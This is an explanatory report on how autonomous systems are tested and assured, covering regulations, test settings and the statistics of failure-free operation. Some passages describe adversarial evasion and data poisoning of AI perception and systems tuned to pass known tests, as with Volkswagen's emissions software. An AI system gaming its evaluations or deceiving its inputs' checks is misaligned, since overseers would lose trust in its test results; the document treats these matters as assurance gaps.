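# Adversarial and long-duration testing of autonomous systems as a basis for assurance

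## What is being tested, and what is assurance?

An autonomous system is a machine or software agent that senses, decides and acts for extended periods without continuous human control. Examples include robotaxis, drones, uncrewed ships and AI agents that work on software tasks for hours. Before such a system enters service, someone has to decide, mostly from tests, whether it is safe and capable enough. That person needs assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that the system will behave acceptably in a stated use. But tests are usually short, take place in mild conditions, and cover only a few of the situations the system will meet in service.

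The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. This requires self-direction and self-sufficiency. Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, and artificial intelligence is one means of carrying it out. A vehicle that runs entirely on hand-written rules can be autonomous.

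Engineers can test some decision-making machines by traditional means. Anti-lock brakes, for example, decide when to release the wheel by comparing a simple sensor reading with a threshold. According to *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), the difficulty starts when software combines many inputs, maintains an internal model of its surroundings and works out its own courses of action. If such a machine does the wrong thing, the fault may lie in what it perceived, how it reasoned or which action it selected, and testers may not be able to tell which from its behaviour alone.

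Many systems are autonomous only some of the time. A driverless truck might handle clear roads alone, pull over at a construction site, wait for a remote operator to guide it past the flagger, and then continue by itself. Testing has to cover the truck driving alone, driving with the operator's help, each handover between the two, and cases where the operator should step in but doesn't.

### What the operator used to do

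A ship's crew does many things that no specification lists, such as smelling smoke or noticing that a buoy is not where the chart shows it. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) point out in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* that testers have traditionally relied on operators' training and common sense for much of their safety assurance, both on the test range and in the field. Operators spend years learning to avoid trouble, and much of what they know has never been written down. Without an operator, somebody must anticipate those situations, design a response and test it. The Department of Defense describes this change as a shift of safety responsibility from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

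Removing people also changes how failures are distributed. Human captains differ, so one captain's blind spot usually endangers one ship. Machines with the same design and training are likely to share blind spots. Sparrow and colleagues warn of what engineers call common-cause failure, in which a whole force of such machines might fail in the same way, possibly at once.

Human operators are an imperfect benchmark. Even with highly trained operators, the US military loses people and millions of dollars of equipment in accidents every year. An autonomous system may avoid the errors of a tired or distracted crew but introduce others. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between uses.

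### Verification, validation and assurance

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. Validation checks whether the specification, and the system built to it, are right for the intended use, so a system can pass verification and still fail validation.

The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Engineers who are not autonomy specialists might write "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which contradict each other. They might instead list the objects that the arm must avoid. The arm can then pass verification against every item on the list and still knock over a coffee cup that nobody thought to include. Verification will not find this flaw because the flaw is in the requirement.

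Validation can also lapse without any change to the machine. Suppose an air force buys an uncrewed surveillance aircraft that navigates by satellite, and later sends it into a war where the enemy jams satellite signals. The aircraft still meets its specification, but the specification no longer fits the way the aircraft is used.

Test and evaluation provides evidence for both checks. Testers run the system and record what happens, and evaluators compare the results with the requirements and judge what they mean. Engineers can also gather evidence by analysing the design, proving mathematical properties of parts of the software, or studying the service record of similar systems.

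Assurance is broader than any of these. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international standard for this vocabulary, treats it as claims supported by argument and evidence. Developers may set these out in a structured document called an assurance case. The argument matters as much as the data, because if two manufacturers have identical test logs, the one that can show that its tests resemble the intended use has better grounds for confidence.

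Assurance also differs from trust. Trust is an attitude, and it varies with people's experience, education and personality. The Department of Defense separates it from trustworthiness, a property of the system that testers can measure more objectively. Trustworthiness includes effective performance, safety, security, reliability and the ability to report problems that the system cannot handle. Trust is justified when people rely on a system as much as the evidence supports. They can trust it too much, as when a car owner stops watching the road after some uneventful months, or too little, as when a commander leaves a good system unused. A polished demonstration may raise trust a lot while adding almost no evidence.

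Trust in a system is also justified only under particular conditions. Good test results show a user where the system performs well, where it performs badly, and where its performance is still unknown. A user who knows only where it performs well cannot tell when to stop relying on it.

### Where the tests take place

Simulation is the cheapest setting, with software representing the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings. A simulation can run faster than real time and cover very many situations, including ones too dangerous to stage. Its results depend on how well the models match reality, and the Department of Defense treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement for it.

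In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the real computer, and sometimes real sensors or motors, to a simulated world. This exposes faults that a pure simulation can miss, such as a processor too slow to keep up with the incoming data.

On a closed track or range, testers stage events around a real machine as it moves. The machine can be a stand-in for the final product. A developer of flight software might go from simulation to a small drone, then to a modified fighter such as the X-62A VISTA, and finally to the aircraft the software is meant for.

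In a supervised field trial, the system operates where it will be used, with a person ready to take over. The supervisor may still fail to prevent an accident, as in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver aboard struck and killed a pedestrian crossing a road at night. A supervised trial also measures the combined performance of the system and its supervisor. If testers do not record each takeover and work out what would have happened without it, they will mistake the supervisor's skill for the system's.

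The final setting is monitored deployment, in which operators keep collecting data and looking for faults while the system is in service. The Department of Defense expects future autonomous systems to need testing after acceptance. Their uses are often too complex to test completely beforehand, and many of the worst failures are very rare.

These settings can be mixed. For example, a real boat could steer around ships that exist only in its data feed. Military testers distinguish live, virtual and constructive elements. Live means real equipment in a real place, virtual means real people operating simulated equipment, and constructive means simulated people operating simulated equipment.

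Testing also differs by purpose. Developmental testing is meant to find faults and check technical requirements while engineers are still building the system. Operational testing checks whether typical users can do the job with the system in realistic conditions. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), operational testers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems judge effectiveness (whether the system accomplishes the mission) and suitability (whether its users can keep it working in service). Where it applies, they and live-fire testers also judge survivability (how well the system withstands a hostile environment). Their measures include how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly and how often it does something unintended.

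Good developmental results do not guarantee good operational ones. The think tank CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance. For example, a camera system might identify nearly every vessel in a library of photographs but be of little use to a crew ashore if its alerts reach them two minutes late.

### Conditions of use and failure rates

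The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate. For a robotaxi, it might be certain streets at any time of day, at speeds below 45 miles an hour and without snow. The operational profile also specifies how often each condition and demand occurs. Two cities can fall within the same domain but have different profiles if it rains ten days a year in one and 150 in the other.

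A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure, such as an hour, a mile or a mission. It means little until someone has said what counts as a failure, and it always belongs to a profile. If condition *i* takes up a share *pᵢ* of operating time and the system fails at rate *λᵢ* in that condition, the overall rate is

λ = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + … + pₙλₙ

Suppose a robotaxi fails once in 10,000 hours on dry roads and once in 100 hours in heavy rain. It would fail about once in 5,000 hours in a city where heavy rain makes up 1% of driving time, and about once in 480 hours where heavy rain makes up 20%. A developer who tested only on dry roads would report one failure in 10,000 hours, which would be accurate only for a city without heavy rain.

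The guidebook's glossary has no entry for operational design domain, operational profile or failure rate. The Department of Defense does use "performance envelope" when discussing test coverage, to mean the range of conditions in which people expect the system to perform. This is close to an operational design domain, but it doesn't include how often each condition arises.

### Three questions, and time

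Much confusion about test results comes from running together three questions.

1. Can the system do the task? A handful of successful runs may be enough to show that it can, at least in the conditions of those runs.
2. How often does it fail in ordinary use? This takes far more exposure, spread across conditions in roughly the proportions of the operational profile.
3. How does it fare against someone who is trying to make it fail?

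The answer to the second question is a poor guide to the third. In ordinary use, a weakness does little harm if the conditions that trigger it seldom arise. An attacker who finds the weakness can create those conditions at will, and so partly chooses the shares *pᵢ* in the formula. Haugh and colleagues give the example of an attacker who repeatedly triggers an uncrewed aircraft's collision avoidance by creating the illusion of a nearby object. This would probably have less effect on an aircraft with a human pilot, who could look out of the window to check for the object.

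The answers to all three questions may change over time. A machine that can do its task on the first day may lose the ability as its sensors get dirty or its memory fills up. Its failure rate may climb with wear, and a long mission gives an attacker more time to watch and prepare. Some systems also keep learning in service, and the Department of Defense regards a test result for these systems as only a snapshot. A vehicle that once got stuck on fallen branches might teach itself to avoid brown surfaces, and then refuse to cross a ploughed field. Haugh and colleagues write that testers, who have traditionally judged a system as it is today, must now also predict what it might become.

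### An example: the patrol boat

A hypothetical coast guard buys an uncrewed boat to patrol a stretch of sea for 60 days at a time. The boat has to follow a route, spot and identify other vessels, keep out of their way and report to a control room ashore. The coast guard accepts it after a single 14-day trial. The water is calm throughout, nobody interferes, and the boat completes the trial without a serious failure.

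The trial is real evidence. The coast guard now knows that:

- the boat can do each part of the job in calm water;
- its engine, sensors, computers and radio can work together for 336 hours;
- serious failures in calm water are not very frequent, although 336 clear hours leave room for a rate that would be unacceptable over a 60-day mission.

It does not know:

- how the boat behaves in heavy seas or fog, or with spray freezing on its cameras;
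- how often it makes the kind of rare mistake that two weeks would probably not contain;
- what happens between day 15 and day 60, as salt builds up on the lenses, weed grows on the hull and log files fill the disk;
- what the boat does if someone jams its satellite navigation, sends it false position signals or drags a net across its path;
- whether the people in the control room still react promptly to an alert in the seventh week;
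- whether ten boats of the same design would all fail on the same bad night;
- whether any of these results will hold after the next software update.

The trial lasted less than a quarter of one mission. Extending it in calm water would give a more precise failure rate for those conditions but leave most of the second list unaddressed. Trials in rougher conditions would address more of the list, and they are easier to justify with an uncrewed boat. CNAS argues that US test safety policies should take account of the different risk to human life when a platform carries no crew. The coast guard may lose a boat in a storm test, but no crew would be at risk.

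The length of each run also matters. Sixty boats at sea for one day each log 1,440 hours, as many as one boat on a full 60-day mission, but they provide no evidence of how a boat performs after the first day.

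## What do current test frameworks require, and what do they leave out?

The coast guard in the example accepted its boat after 14 calm days. Whether a real buyer or manufacturer could do the same depends on the rules in its field. Vehicle regulators and the US military have written detailed rules for autonomous systems, while aviation and shipping authorities started later. Most of the rules specify what kinds of evidence a developer must produce and how to organise it, but they are much vaguer about how much is enough.

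### Roads: the UN regulations

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body that writes common rules for vehicles, adopted two texts on automated driving. The vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT explains in *The UN GTR for ADS* that the texts share technical requirements but take effect differently. Under UN Regulation No. 185, one country's authority approves a vehicle type and other participating countries accept that approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries to write into their own law. It also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly steps in afterwards.

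Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object within six months of a notice dated 30 July 2026, so it can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* underestimated the wait at roughly one month. China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

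Under the UN rules, a manufacturer has to:

- run a safety management system, meaning documented company processes for finding and controlling hazards over the product's whole life, and open it to auditors;
- write a safety case for the driving system;
- test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulators are credible;
- fit a recorder that stores safety-relevant data;
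- monitor the vehicles in service and report on how they perform.

The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers have a lot of freedom in how they show this. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they are asked to explain how they apply the benchmark, and no approach is presumed to be better than another. One company might compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Another might build a mathematical model of an attentive driver and check whether its system avoids every simulated crash that the model avoids. The two methods could give different answers for the same vehicle.

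The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) objected to this part of the draft in comments to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. It accepts the human driver as a general concept but wants objective criteria, so that a manufacturer knows what it is certifying and the regulator can check it.

Authorities can also run their own tests, called confirmatory tests in the regulation. Under a European Commission proposal for the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the choice of scenarios would depend on the driving feature, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case. Assessors may also use the manufacturer's description of the system and its safety claims, and may run the tests in simulation. An assessor who relies heavily on the safety case will mostly test hazards that the manufacturer has already thought of.

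The drafters are still working on these rules. In papers for an October 2026 meeting, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation 185 has some requirements with no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions that match no requirement. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. Assessors can see little of how such a model reaches a decision, may struggle to reproduce its behaviour, and may be unable to find the cause of an accident.

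For systems already released, the draft that Consumer Reports reviewed required prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant events and periodic reports on trends. Consumer Reports wants US reports to include the miles driven with the system engaged, so that NHTSA can calculate crash rates. Regulators would also like warning signs that appear before crashes. For the October meeting, the European Commission described research on how well simple measurements separate crashes from normal driving, using a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Such indicators could support monitoring, though the Commission plans to extend the analysis to other data.

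### Roads: standards for developers

International standards provide some of the engineering detail. The older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken brake sensor. ISO 21448 covers systems that have no fault but still do something dangerous because of a limit in their sensors or algorithms, or because of foreseeable misuse. For example, a camera can work perfectly while the software behind it fails to recognise an overturned lorry. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, links ISO 21448 to rare conditions and conditions unlike the training data. Developers test the conditions they know can trigger such failures and search for others. They also set their own targets for how much validation is enough.

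ISO 34502 describes how to derive test scenarios by considering what could disturb the vehicle's perception (glare or a hidden pedestrian), what other traffic might do (a car cutting in) and what could upset the vehicle's control (a gust of wind or ice). It covers only limited-access highways and leaves out cybersecurity. A companion standard, published as BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, explains how to turn a scenario into a test case with a stated objective, inputs, steps and expected result. It includes criteria for judging how frequent, critical and complex a scenario is, as well as coverage of the requirements and the operational domain.

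UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, focuses on the safety case. It lists many topics for developers to address, and an independent assessor examines the result. It does not require developers to drive a set number of miles or pass a set list of tests, so a developer can conform with very little road testing if its argument for needing so little is sound.

### Defence

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The 2023 version requires realistic tests of whether a weapon works as expected against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. If the system changes after initial operational testing, it must undergo further testing, including regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the change has not broken anything. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before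 fielding.

The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual covers methods in more detail, especially for data. Developers have a training set to teach the model, a validation set to tune it and a test set to assess it. Testers keep another, independent set that shares no examples with these and withhold it from the developers, so a developer cannot pass the parts of the evaluation that use it by fitting the model to the test. This set has to represent real operations and include examples unlike those the model learned from, and it should grow over time.

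The manual also covers deliberate attack. Its part on live-fire testing requires testers to include evasion (manipulating or deceiving an AI system so that it gives wrong results) and data poisoning (tampering with the data used to train or test it). They must also consider how an attacker could reach the system through its data, model and sensors. The part on testing AI models lists performance under adversarial attack among the things that testing "may include".

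Operational testers have to define criteria for whether their testing is adequate. Suggested criteria include how much the test data differ from the training data and whether the test data contain combinations of features that occur in real operations. The manual sets no threshold for either criterion and no minimum test length. The coast guard could have accepted its boat after 14 days without violating any numerical requirement in the manual, although it would have had trouble showing that calm water represented its operations.

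Each programme also needs a plan for monitoring the system after fielding and criteria that trigger new testing. Test organisations must help detect data drift, a gradual change in the data the system receives, and support ways to disengage the system or return to an earlier version if it starts to behave badly.

Despite its broader title, the manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. The Department of Defense plans to extend it when test procedures for those methods mature. If an uncrewed boat used a language model to plan its patrol, the manual would not cover that planner.

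The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing gives advice but imposes no requirements. It covers 29 methods, including assurance cases, boundary testing, failure path testing and testing after acceptance, but none is an endurance test. Adversarial testing gets about two pages, compared with eight for modelling and simulation. The guidebook applies only to systems that act physically in the world, so it does not cover an AI agent that works for days on a computer network.

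### Aviation and shipping

Aviation authorities have long required measured test coverage for conventional software. Under DO-178C, testers of the most critical aircraft software must record which branches and conditions their tests have exercised. This coverage is weak evidence of how a neural network will behave, because its behaviour depends mostly on learned numbers. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, leaving more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 it opened consultation on its first formal proposal for AI trustworthiness. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and approving aircraft products that contain machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025.

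For merchant shipping, the International Maritime Organization has been developing a goal-based code for autonomous cargo ships. Under the code, a shipowner describes how and where the ship will operate and what it will fall back to when something goes wrong, then has to show that the ship can do both safely. In June 2025 the organization's safety committee scheduled a voluntary code for adoption in May 2026 and a mandatory one to enter into force in January 2032. The interval is meant to give flag states, the countries that register ships, experience with the voluntary version.

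### The frameworks compared

The table compares the road frameworks, the defence frameworks and R155, the UN cybersecurity regulation for vehicles. "None" means the framework has no such requirement.

| Framework | Attacks on perception or decisions | Minimum duration or endurance | Required coverage measure | Treatment of updates | Monitoring after release | Who judges adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
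| UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | Cybersecurity follows R155; UN summaries mention no attack test | UN summaries mention none | UN summaries mention none | Manufacturer keeps the safety case valid | Required, with reports to the authority | Approval authority; under self-certification, mainly the manufacturer |
| ISO 21448 | Outside its scope | None; developer sets a validation target | None; developer argues that testing is sufficient | Developer reassesses the change | Required | Developer |
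| UL 4600 | Safety case must address security | None | None | Developer revises the safety case | Required, using safety indicators | Independent assessor |
| UN R155 | Covers cyber threats to electrical or electronic components | None | None; manufacturer works through a list of threats | Separate regulation, R156 | Required for cyberattacks | Approval authority |
| Directive 3000.09 and Department of Defense manual | Live-fire tests must include evasion and poisoning | None | Testers must define criteria; no threshold | Retesting, including regression tests | Required | Test agencies, with senior review for some programmes |
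| Department of Defense guidebook | Advised, in about two pages | No endurance method | Discussed; none required | Advises repeated testing | Advises testing after acceptance | Assigns no roles |

Current frameworks cover monitoring best and duration least. Regulators rely on service data to fill gaps in pre-release testing. This works better for a robotaxi fleet, which produces data every day, than for a missile that sits in storage for years or for a failure so severe that even one is unacceptable. Monitoring can also reveal an endurance problem only after customers have encountered it.

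### Attacks that fall between safety and security rules

Suppose somebody sticks a printed pattern on a stop sign, and a robotaxi misidentifies it as a speed limit sign. The camera works correctly, and nobody has altered the software or entered the vehicle's network. Safety engineers who follow ISO 21448 have probably tested signs covered in snow, dirt or ordinary graffiti, but the standard excludes cybersecurity threats. Security engineers follow R155, which in the EUR-Lex version defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and nobody has attacked a component in the usual sense. Each team could reasonably assume that the other is responsible for testing this case.

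ISO/SAE 21434, a second security standard, describes how manufacturers should analyse threats, set security goals and verify that they have met them across a vehicle's life. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK body that approves vehicle types, treats it as a close match for R155, so following both adds little to following one.

R155 does address some attacks through sensors. Its annexed list of threats includes false satellite-navigation messages and the use of a magnet to fool a gearbox sensor. A careful manufacturer could also include an altered road sign in its threat analysis, and an assessor could ask about it. But the more an attack relies on changing the vehicle's surroundings rather than the vehicle itself, the less clearly either set of rules requires anyone to test for it.

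The reporting rules also focus on the vehicle's on-board computers. One proposal for the UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would make manufacturers report any identified cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of these computers. This is broader than the earlier wording, which covered only units that an attacker had already compromised, but the proposal also drops an entry for manipulation of the driving system's control channel. If an attacker altered a stop sign and caused a crash, the manufacturer might record an ordinary perception error, and the regulator might never learn of the attack.

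Another gap is that UN Regulation R155 does not define how to manage the risk of attacks through a remote operator's computers. In an April 2026 presentation to the UN's cybersecurity group, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), the UK said that the regulation requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers. A robotaxi operator, however, is a customer. If attackers take over the operator's computers, the vehicles may receive unauthorised requests that appear to come from a legitimate source. The UK proposed that manufacturers identify the risks and tell operators the minimum security controls their workstations need.

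Part of the cause is that the UN's automated driving rules and cybersecurity rules come from separate working groups with separate experts. The cybersecurity group put a review of the driving regulation's cyber and software requirements on its April 2026 agenda, according to GlobalAutoRegs, two months before the final vote.

The US military manual avoids much of this problem because its definition of evasion covers any deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system, whether with malware, a laser or a sticker. Carrying out the test is harder, and the guidebook's two pages give little guidance to a team that has never done one.

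### Sufficient testing without a number

Most regulators have chosen words such as "adequate" and "free of unreasonable risk" rather than numerical thresholds. They could in principle require evidence that a robotaxi has fewer than a stated number of serious crashes per million miles, with a stated level of confidence, or that tests cover a certain share of the combinations of weather, road type and traffic.

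The two UN texts deliberately rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, as Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The EU's earlier rule for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, supplements performance tests with the manufacturer's safety documentation because the systems are so complex. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, also presents the safety case as the alternative to a single performance figure.

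The usual defence of this approach is that manufacturers would game fixed tests. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, using software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced emissions only during testing. A similar problem can arise with driving systems even if nobody cheats. If engineers know which 50 scenarios decide approval, they will focus on those, and the system may improve much less everywhere else.

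Fixed tests can also become outdated. Most track protocols were developed for driver-assistance features such as emergency braking, where a human driver remains in charge. *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, examines the difficulties of applying those protocols to vehicles that drive themselves. Waymo has an interest in how regulators test its vehicles, but the mismatch is real. For example, a test might require a car to approach an obstacle at a set speed when an automated vehicle would have slowed down much earlier. The tester then has to override the behaviour that the test was supposed to measure.

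These are good arguments against relying on a short, published list of scenarios, but weaker ones against numerical limits. A regulator can set a maximum failure rate and let the developer choose the tests, so the developer has no set list of scenarios to prepare for. Assessors can also keep their scenarios secret and replace them regularly, much as US military testers withhold their independent data. Some fixed tests can be combined with open-ended ones. A document on driving scenarios from DGITM (2025), a directorate of the French transport ministry, describes UN work that combined the widest possible range of foreseeable situations with about ten "essential" scenarios that everyone must test.

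Setting a maximum failure rate would also create problems. The same rate might not suit both a dry city and a wet one. Regulators would have to decide how much risk the public should accept, and many would probably prefer a word like "unreasonable", which leaves the amount unspecified. Some would fear that manufacturers would do only enough to meet the limit.

Without a numerical requirement, assurance depends heavily on who reviews the safety case. Under type approval, an authority examines it before the vehicle goes on sale. In the United States, no one outside the company has to examine it, and Consumer Reports warns that a safety case could become an unreviewed self-attestation. It wants NHTSA to evaluate the claims itself or require independent experts to do so. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and on verification and validation, and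 plans to take comments until at least July 2027.

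## How much operation without failure shows that a system is safe?

Suppose a regulator set a maximum failure rate for robotaxis. The most direct way for a developer to show that its cars stay below that rate would be to drive them a long way and count the failures. Even if there were none, the test would support only a limited claim about the failure rate, and the limit is easy to calculate.

### The zero-failure rule

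If failures arrive independently at a constant average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

P(no failures) = e^(−rn)

The higher the rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, a tester picks a small probability, usually 5%, and works out which rate would make the record that unlikely:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, and r ≈ 3.0/n

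After *n* miles without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3.0/*n* per mile. To claim a rate below *r* with the same confidence, the tester needs 3.0/*r* miles without a failure. The 3.0 rises to 4.6 for 99% confidence and falls to 0.7 for 50%.

The coast guard's boat ran for 336 hours without a serious failure. The rule gives an upper limit on its failure rate of 3.0/336 per hour, or about one failure every 112 hours. A boat failing at that rate would average 13 serious failures on a 60-day mission. To show with 95% confidence that the boat has at least a 90% chance of finishing such a mission without a serious failure, the coast guard would need about 41,000 failure-free hours, or about 28 missions.

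"95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. Calculating that probability also requires a judgment, made before the test, about how good the system is likely to be.

### How far would a car have to drive?

The best-known application of the rule is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It uses the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that driverless cars are no worse, a developer would need to drive them 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. If one person died during the test, the developer would need about 435 million miles in total.

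Kalra and Paddock also considered two harder goals. The first is to estimate the failure rate to within 20%. The precision of an estimate depends on the number of failures observed, and this goal requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. The second goal is to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. If their true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, a trial of 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of showing that they were safer, and an 80% chance would require 11 billion miles. The table gives the miles needed for deaths and for two more common events.

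| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

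Smaller improvements take more driving to prove. If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles to show this. The human rate has also fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, so the standard for comparison changes over time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before releasing their cars, and that some uncertainty would remain even with other methods.

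### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets a much harder target, commonly requiring that critical aircraft systems have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this demand is not extravagant, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

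At 25 miles an hour, human driving causes about one death per 3.7 million hours. The aviation target is roughly 270 times stricter, and showing that a system meets it under the zero-failure rule would take 3 billion hours without a failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy of the system, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

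Testers who fix each bug as they find it, plot the improvement and extrapolate may still need an impractical amount of testing time. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried this method with data from six programs. For one of them, the fitted curve reached the required failure rate only after 23 bugs had been removed, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Testing faster than real time helps with a system that receives one input a day, but it helps less with a flight control computer, which handles ten or more a second.

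Fixing bugs improves reliability more slowly as testing continues, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. In a military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers need another long run without failure to rule that out.

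Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for an observer with no prior opinion of a system: after *t* hours without failure, the chance that it survives another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000.

Other evidence adds only limited assurance. If all *n* systems built with a development method have succeeded, the same reasoning puts the chance that the next one will succeed at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so even after ten successes there is a one-in-twelve chance that the next system will fail. Engineers can have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by voting, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof covers a model of the system and its surroundings, and the model may be wrong. According to *Software Reliability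 and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

### Adding what engineers already know

The zero-failure rule leaves out what engineers knew about a system before the test. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge through a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate and which the assessor updates with the test results. But assessors can rarely justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the parts they chose without evidence.

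Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, get round this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only three things:

- a target failure rate, ε, that the engineers designed for;
- the probability, θ, that the system meets the target;
- a floor that no real system could beat, since even a car with perfect software can lose a tyre.

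Many priors fit these statements. The method uses whichever of them gives the least confidence in the developer's claim. With no failures in the test, the worst prior puts probability θ on the target itself and the rest just above *p*, the limit that the developer wants to claim. The clean miles needed for 95% confidence are then

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. Zhao and colleagues took *p* as the human death rate and ε as a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the car meets this target needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. The formula matches RAND's 275 million at a prior confidence of about one half. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no miles at all, so a careless prior could approve a car that had never been on a road.

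The argument then depends on what could justify 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means. They would also look at how often similar subsystems, verified in the same way, later proved free of safety faults. This is reasonable in principle, but good data are scarce. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor with no prior knowledge would need eight earlier systems that had all met the target to reach 90%, and no company has eight car designs that it knows to be 100 times safer than human drivers.

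The method also becomes much stricter after a death. The assessor's statements can be read to mean that a car that meets the target is practically perfect. A death would be almost impossible for such a car, so it is strong evidence that the car being tested doesn't meet the target. After one death, a developer who wants to claim a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles needs 1.15 billion miles with a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, and 3.9 billion with the conservative method and 90% prior confidence. After 43 deaths, a developer who wants to claim a rate below 0.87 needs 6.4 billion miles with the first prior and 79 billion with the conservative method.

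With this method, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the failure rate is below the target, ε, because the assessor has said nothing about rates lower than that.

### When the log leaves out the type of failure

All these calculations treat all failures alike. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when records show that a failure occurred but not what kind it was. Its example is a runtime monitor, a component that checks a car's planned movements and intervenes if one looks dangerous. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger.

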